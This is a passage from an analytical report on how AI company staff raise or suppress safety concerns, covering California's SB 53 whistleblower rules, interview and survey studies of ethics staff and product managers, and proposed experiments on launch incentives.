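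The law could also exclude trivial complaints without excluding most employees. It already requires a reporter to have reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger, and that test would work as well for a product engineer as for a risk evaluator. But the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries excludes serious dangers too. LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and worries that potential whistleblowers will stay silent because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk is large enough to meet it.

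SB 53 does not protect some of the people who are well placed to notice a problem. AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses, or to evaluate how dangerous the models are. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors, but amendments removed that protection, according to the analysis for the California State Assembly.

Narrow coverage can also make reports less anonymous. If only 30 people at a company can use its channel, and only four of them have worked on a model, it may be easy to guess who reported a problem with it. Opening the channel to all staff would protect evaluators as well as engineers.

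From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received from covered employees. This information may show whether officials are getting many weak complaints, but not how many serious warnings a broader law would have prompted.

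## What interviews and surveys of AI workers find

The disputes at Uber, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft became public because something went wrong or someone resigned, leaked or protested. They are therefore a poor guide to how often AI companies listen to their staff. Suppose employees raise safety objections to 40 of a company's planned product launches in a year. Managers delay or fix 30 of the products and release the other ten unchanged, and two of those ten hurt people. If newspapers report only those two, the company seems to ignore every warning, although it acted on three quarters of them.

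The company's records can also overstate how often it acts on employees' worries. If employees had doubts about another 60 launches but didn't voice them, the company acted on only 30 worries out of 100.

Interviews and surveys can reach people whose doubts never became a scandal. But most of this research covers technology companies in general, not the few laboratories that build the most advanced models. It also relies heavily on what people say about their own work.

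### Ethics staff and the launch date

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues studied people whose job was to get AI ethics into products. They attended about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars in 2022 and interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The companies had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees.

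The interviewees rarely met open hostility. Colleagues usually said they wanted to help, but problems arose when a recommendation would delay a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and they worked to deadlines that executives had set to beat investors' expectations. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

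Ethics staff had good experiences when teams consulted them while still designing a product, because their suggestions could shape it. Often, though, teams came to them after training the model and shortly before releasing it. An early objection sets a team back much less from its target than a late one, so a company could reduce the conflict by requiring early review, without changing anyone's bonus.

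Metrics were the second obstacle. One interviewee, called Dave in the study, said that however much people want to do a good job, "quarterly goals will get in the way", whether the goal is revenue or monthly users. Some product teams assumed that making a model fairer would make it less accurate or cost them revenue. Dave said that in his experience, making models fairer did not make them worse.

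At a company that depended on engagement, an intern's team could justify slowing the platform down only by showing that the company would lose more money if it didn't. The intern never saw evidence that strong during his time there. In the multitask model, people neglect work that nobody can measure in favor of work that earns a reward. This company did ask for harm to be measured, but it required a standard of proof that it did not apply to growth. OpenAI's testers faced a similar imbalance in April 2025, when they had only their impressions to set against good usage figures.

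Someone once advised Dave to get the chief executive to base one of the north star metrics on ethics or fairness, which "would have just changed everything". Microsoft tried something like this for security in 2024. But ethics staff also told Ali and colleagues that fairness is hard to turn into a number. When these staff recommended a fairness toolkit, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer.

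The third obstacle, frequent reorganisation, has less to do with targets, and a company without launch bonuses could still face it. The intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff had little formal authority and depended on personal relationships, which each reorganisation could break.

Several interviewees thought that objecting put their careers at risk. One of them, Dave, left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, because he expected to be the one who found a serious fault close to a launch and he saw "no protections in place for me". The study is better evidence that workers feared punishment than that companies punished them, because it doesn't compare the ratings or promotions of people who objected with those of people who didn't.

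It is also unclear how typical the 25 participants were. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. The sample may therefore lack the most frightened employees, but it may also lack contented ones who saw no reason to take part. One participant, a director from outside the ethics field, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised that company for racial bias in its algorithms, so a survey of managers alone could find very few problems even where others see them.

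### Product managers look upwards

Rakova, Yang and colleagues had looked for the causes in how companies are organised before Ali and colleagues did. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), they interviewed practitioners at major companies that develop or use AI, and mapped which structures helped or hindered responsible AI work. They also asked what arrangements practitioners would like to see.

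Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product managers had the power to make or block changes. Software engineers in a 2023 study by Widder and colleagues similarly described product managers as decision-makers whom they first had to convince. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, 80% of them in the technology industry. They then surveyed 303 people in product management, just over half of them American, through the paid research platform Prolific. They registered the survey in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

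The product managers called themselves "guardrails", meaning that they uphold standards that more senior people set. They did not see themselves as gatekeepers who decide what ships. They could do some things on their own initiative, such as reviewing a product with their team or protecting private data. Other actions, such as delaying a shipment, needed incentives from the organisation.

If the product managers are right, an engineer who takes an objection to one of them may be talking to someone who can't act on it either. Product managers have an interest in saying this, since it makes their bosses responsible. But Ali and colleagues' interviewees also complained most about a lack of support from leadership, and they had no obvious reason to make excuses for product managers.

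Smith and colleagues found that leadership commitment and company principles made some responsible practices up to fourteen times more likely. They used logistic regression, which normally gives results as odds ratios, so fourteen may be an odds ratio, which would overstate the increase in probability. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of product managers follow a practice without committed leaders, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 14 gives odds of 3.5, which is a probability of 78%. In this example, about four times as many product managers would follow the practice with committed leaders, which is still a very strong association.

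The association may not be entirely causal. Companies with committed leaders may also hire more careful product managers, and people who think well of their company may answer both questions favourably. The survey was also open to any product manager who used generative AI at work, even just to draft emails, or who was building it into products, so few of the 303 respondents are likely to have decided whether to release a major AI model.

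*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of the whole field, suggests that the older findings still hold. It covers 161 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The reviewers found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI, the work had become more professional and routine, and companies had adopted more toolkits and guidelines. Practitioners still lacked training and organisational support. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well but are also part of it.

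About 80% of the studies in the review included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia, so they provide little evidence about Chinese AI companies. All of the studies predate OpenAI's training pauses in 2026.

### Inside the leading laboratories

The biggest AI laboratories are harder to study because they employ fewer people and guard more secrets. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government that found significant safety concerns among workers at some of the leading companies. One of the report's co-authors told Perrigo that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". This is the impression of someone who had talked to staff, and it doesn't show what share of them were worried.

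The non-profit AIWI has interviewed current and former insiders about their companies' reporting systems. Its appeal *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* says that many employees don't know, understand or trust these systems. One insider told AIWI, "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures". "Many" could mean a fifth of the interviewees or four fifths, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing non-profit probably trust their employers less than other employees do. The finding is still plausible, because most of the big developers have not published their policies. A company could easily test it by asking a random sample of staff where they would report a dangerous model.

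AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The questions cover what concerns people know about, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use. AIWI says it will publish a report.

To keep impostors out of its anonymous survey without identifying respondents, AIWI plans to recruit through verified routes, ask questions that only insiders would know how to answer, and remove contradictory responses. Respondents need not name their employer, which protects them but makes it harder to tell whether distrust is common across companies or concentrated at one. AIWI does not intend to rank companies anyway. It advertises "no metadata collection" on the survey page, but says further down that it monitors metadata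 on how people complete the survey. This inconsistency might deter cautious employees from taking part.

Even honest respondents may answer a rating question more favourably than they would in conversation. Tamme and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied this at a global management consulting firm, where employees rated several themes in a survey and then discussed them with an AI voice interviewer in the same session. In 9 to 18 of the 44 sessions (20–41%), someone gave a favourable rating and then raised a substantive concern. The range depends on how high a rating has to be to count as favourable. Even in conversation, employees softened and limited the concerns they raised.

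The study is small and was not done at an AI developer, but it may help explain why Uber's 2018 staff survey was so much more positive than what employees told journalists. If the same thing happened at Uber, some of the 82% who said they could safely report concerns may also have had serious worries.

### The survey in which 82% kept quiet

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) describes a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Fifty-four percent said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

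If the survey is sound, the 40% figure matters most, because the other evidence that unvested equity keeps people quiet is mainly arithmetic and individual stories, such as Jacob Coxon's decision to leave Anthropic two months before his options vested.

But the question is much broader than the headline. It combines safety with capability and accuracy, and it covers a person's whole time at work. The 82% would include an engineer who said nothing about a model that could help make a weapon, but also one who once let a colleague exaggerate a chatbot's accuracy, to avoid embarrassing the boss. The term "AI workers" is also vague, and could mean researchers at OpenAI or people who add chatbots to shopping websites.

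Other surveys have measured silence in different ways, with very different results. HRreview's *Workers ‘staying silent’ over harmful AI errors for fear of retaliation* describes one by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. It covered employees who use AI, not those who build it, and 28% had seen AI tools produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased.

| Survey | Who answered | What they said |
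|---|---|---|
| Movchan Agency, reported by Mousicos | "AI workers" | 82% had at some time kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern |
| Writer, reported by HRreview | Employees who use AI at work | About 30% did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour |
| Uber's internal survey, 2018 | Self-driving staff | 4% disagreed that they could report safety concerns without retaliation |

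These results don't contradict each other. Someone can feel safe reporting a danger and still have kept quiet once in a meeting.

A biased sample could have produced the 82%. If half of all AI workers had kept quiet, they would need to be about four and a half times as likely as the rest to answer the survey to produce that figure. If the true share were 30%, they would need to be nearly eleven times as likely. Selection that strong would be surprising in a random sample, but less so if the invitation told people that the survey was about silence. To judge the figure, a reader needs to know how many people took part, where they came from and how their jobs were verified.

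Movchan Agency, which ran the survey, is a public relations firm in Britain that has used fake publicists. In July 2026, a journalist at Futurism received a pitch from a publicist named June Barton, whose portrait carried the watermark of a website that generates AI faces. Harrison Dupré (2026) traced her to Movchan in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*. PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026) reports that the agency admitted using fake publicists without its clients' knowledge.

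Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) reports that there were more than a dozen of them. The agency's founder, Nadya Movchan, began her explanation by citing a problem with the reputation of the firm's email domain. Over the years, the agency had also sent the Tech.eu journalist plenty of legitimate pitches, which had led to real interviews.

The agency invented publicists, which is a good reason not to take its word for who the respondents were, though it doesn't show that the agency invented them too. Many respondents said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position. That answer benefits the agency, because public relations firms sell help with public positions. The survey therefore deserves almost no weight as an estimate of how many AI workers keep quiet. Other researchers could still use its list of reasons for keeping quiet,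 and ask a better sample about blacklisting and equity.

For comparison, ethical concerns about products seem fairly common among software developers in general, and need not involve a launch target or a danger to life. In the survey *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 57% of 217 respondents said their organisation's software raised ethical concerns, though only 8% reported several. Of the 181 who answered a further question, 38% said someone had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The written comments were mostly about privacy, such as the handling of health data and the sale of personal information.

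### People who did report

Fear of retaliation is often justified. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that this fear, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40–80% of its whistleblowing cases. Reporting harmed the whistleblower's career in 43–57% of cases, and four people received death threats. As their cases went on, whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent recipients outside the organisation.

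Only 13% reported anonymously. This isn't evidence that whistleblowers dislike anonymity, because successful anonymous reports rarely become case studies about a known person. The career figures have the same selection bias, since employees whose managers listen and fix the problem have no reason to go further and never enter the sample. The 30 cases show that serious retaliation happens and that fear of it is reasonable, but they are not enough to estimate how likely it is for an engineer deciding whether to raise a concern.

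### How to measure the effect of a target

Ali and colleagues' interviewees believed that launch dates and metrics took priority over ethics, and they were well placed to see it. But companies with aggressive launch dates may also have leaders who care little about safety and might overrule the same objections without any target. Interviews can't show which explanation is right, because nobody sees what the same company would have done under different goals. A survey that finds more silence at companies with large bonuses would have the same problem.

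Experiments can separate them but are rare in this field. Of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, 28 used surveys, and only two used controlled experiments.

In the cheapest experiment, researchers would give several hundred product managers the same test results for a fictional chatbot, tell a random half that their bonus depended on releasing it by June, and ask everyone whether they would delay. No company would have to cooperate. But some people may say they would delay when they wouldn't with a real bonus at stake.

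A company with many product teams could run a better test. It would choose half of the teams at random and promise them that a delay caused by a good-faith safety concern would not count against their targets or ratings. The other half would keep the usual rules. Researchers would compare the share of launches that each group delayed or changed for safety reasons.

They should count all launches, not only those that drew objections, because the promise would probably bring out milder concerns. Managers might rightly dismiss more of those, which could make the promise look harmful. They should also not judge success by the number of reports alone, since a drop could mean either that products are safer or that workers are keeping concerns to themselves. Outside reviewers could examine a sample of launches from both groups, without knowing which group each came from, to see whether the delays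 had fixed real problems.

The experiment would need a lot of launches. Suppose teams under the usual rules delay 10% of them for safety, and the promise raises this to 20%. The standard formula for the size of each group is

n = 7.84 × (p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / (p1 − p2)²

where p1 and p2 are the two shares, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Here n is about 196, so the company would need roughly 400 launches in total, and more if launches by the same team tend to resemble each other. Showing that the promise prevents disasters would be far harder. If 1% of launches cause serious harm and the promise halves that, each group would need about 4,700 launches.

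Large companies release enough features and updates for the smaller experiment, but no laboratory releases 400 major models. The results would therefore apply better to decisions like OpenAI's April 2025 update than to training a new frontier model.

If a company refused to experiment, its records might still help show whether targets lead teams to overrule safety objections. Near the end of a quarter, some teams are just short of their target while others have just passed it. The two groups should be similar in most respects, but only the first still needs a launch to meet its target. If teams in that group overrule comparable safety objections more often, the target is probably the reason. Outside researchers could check this only if the company shared its records.

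In 2024, Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review at the same time, which left no group for comparison. If it had started with a random half of its divisions and added the rest a year later, it could have found out whether the new goal led teams to delay insecure products.
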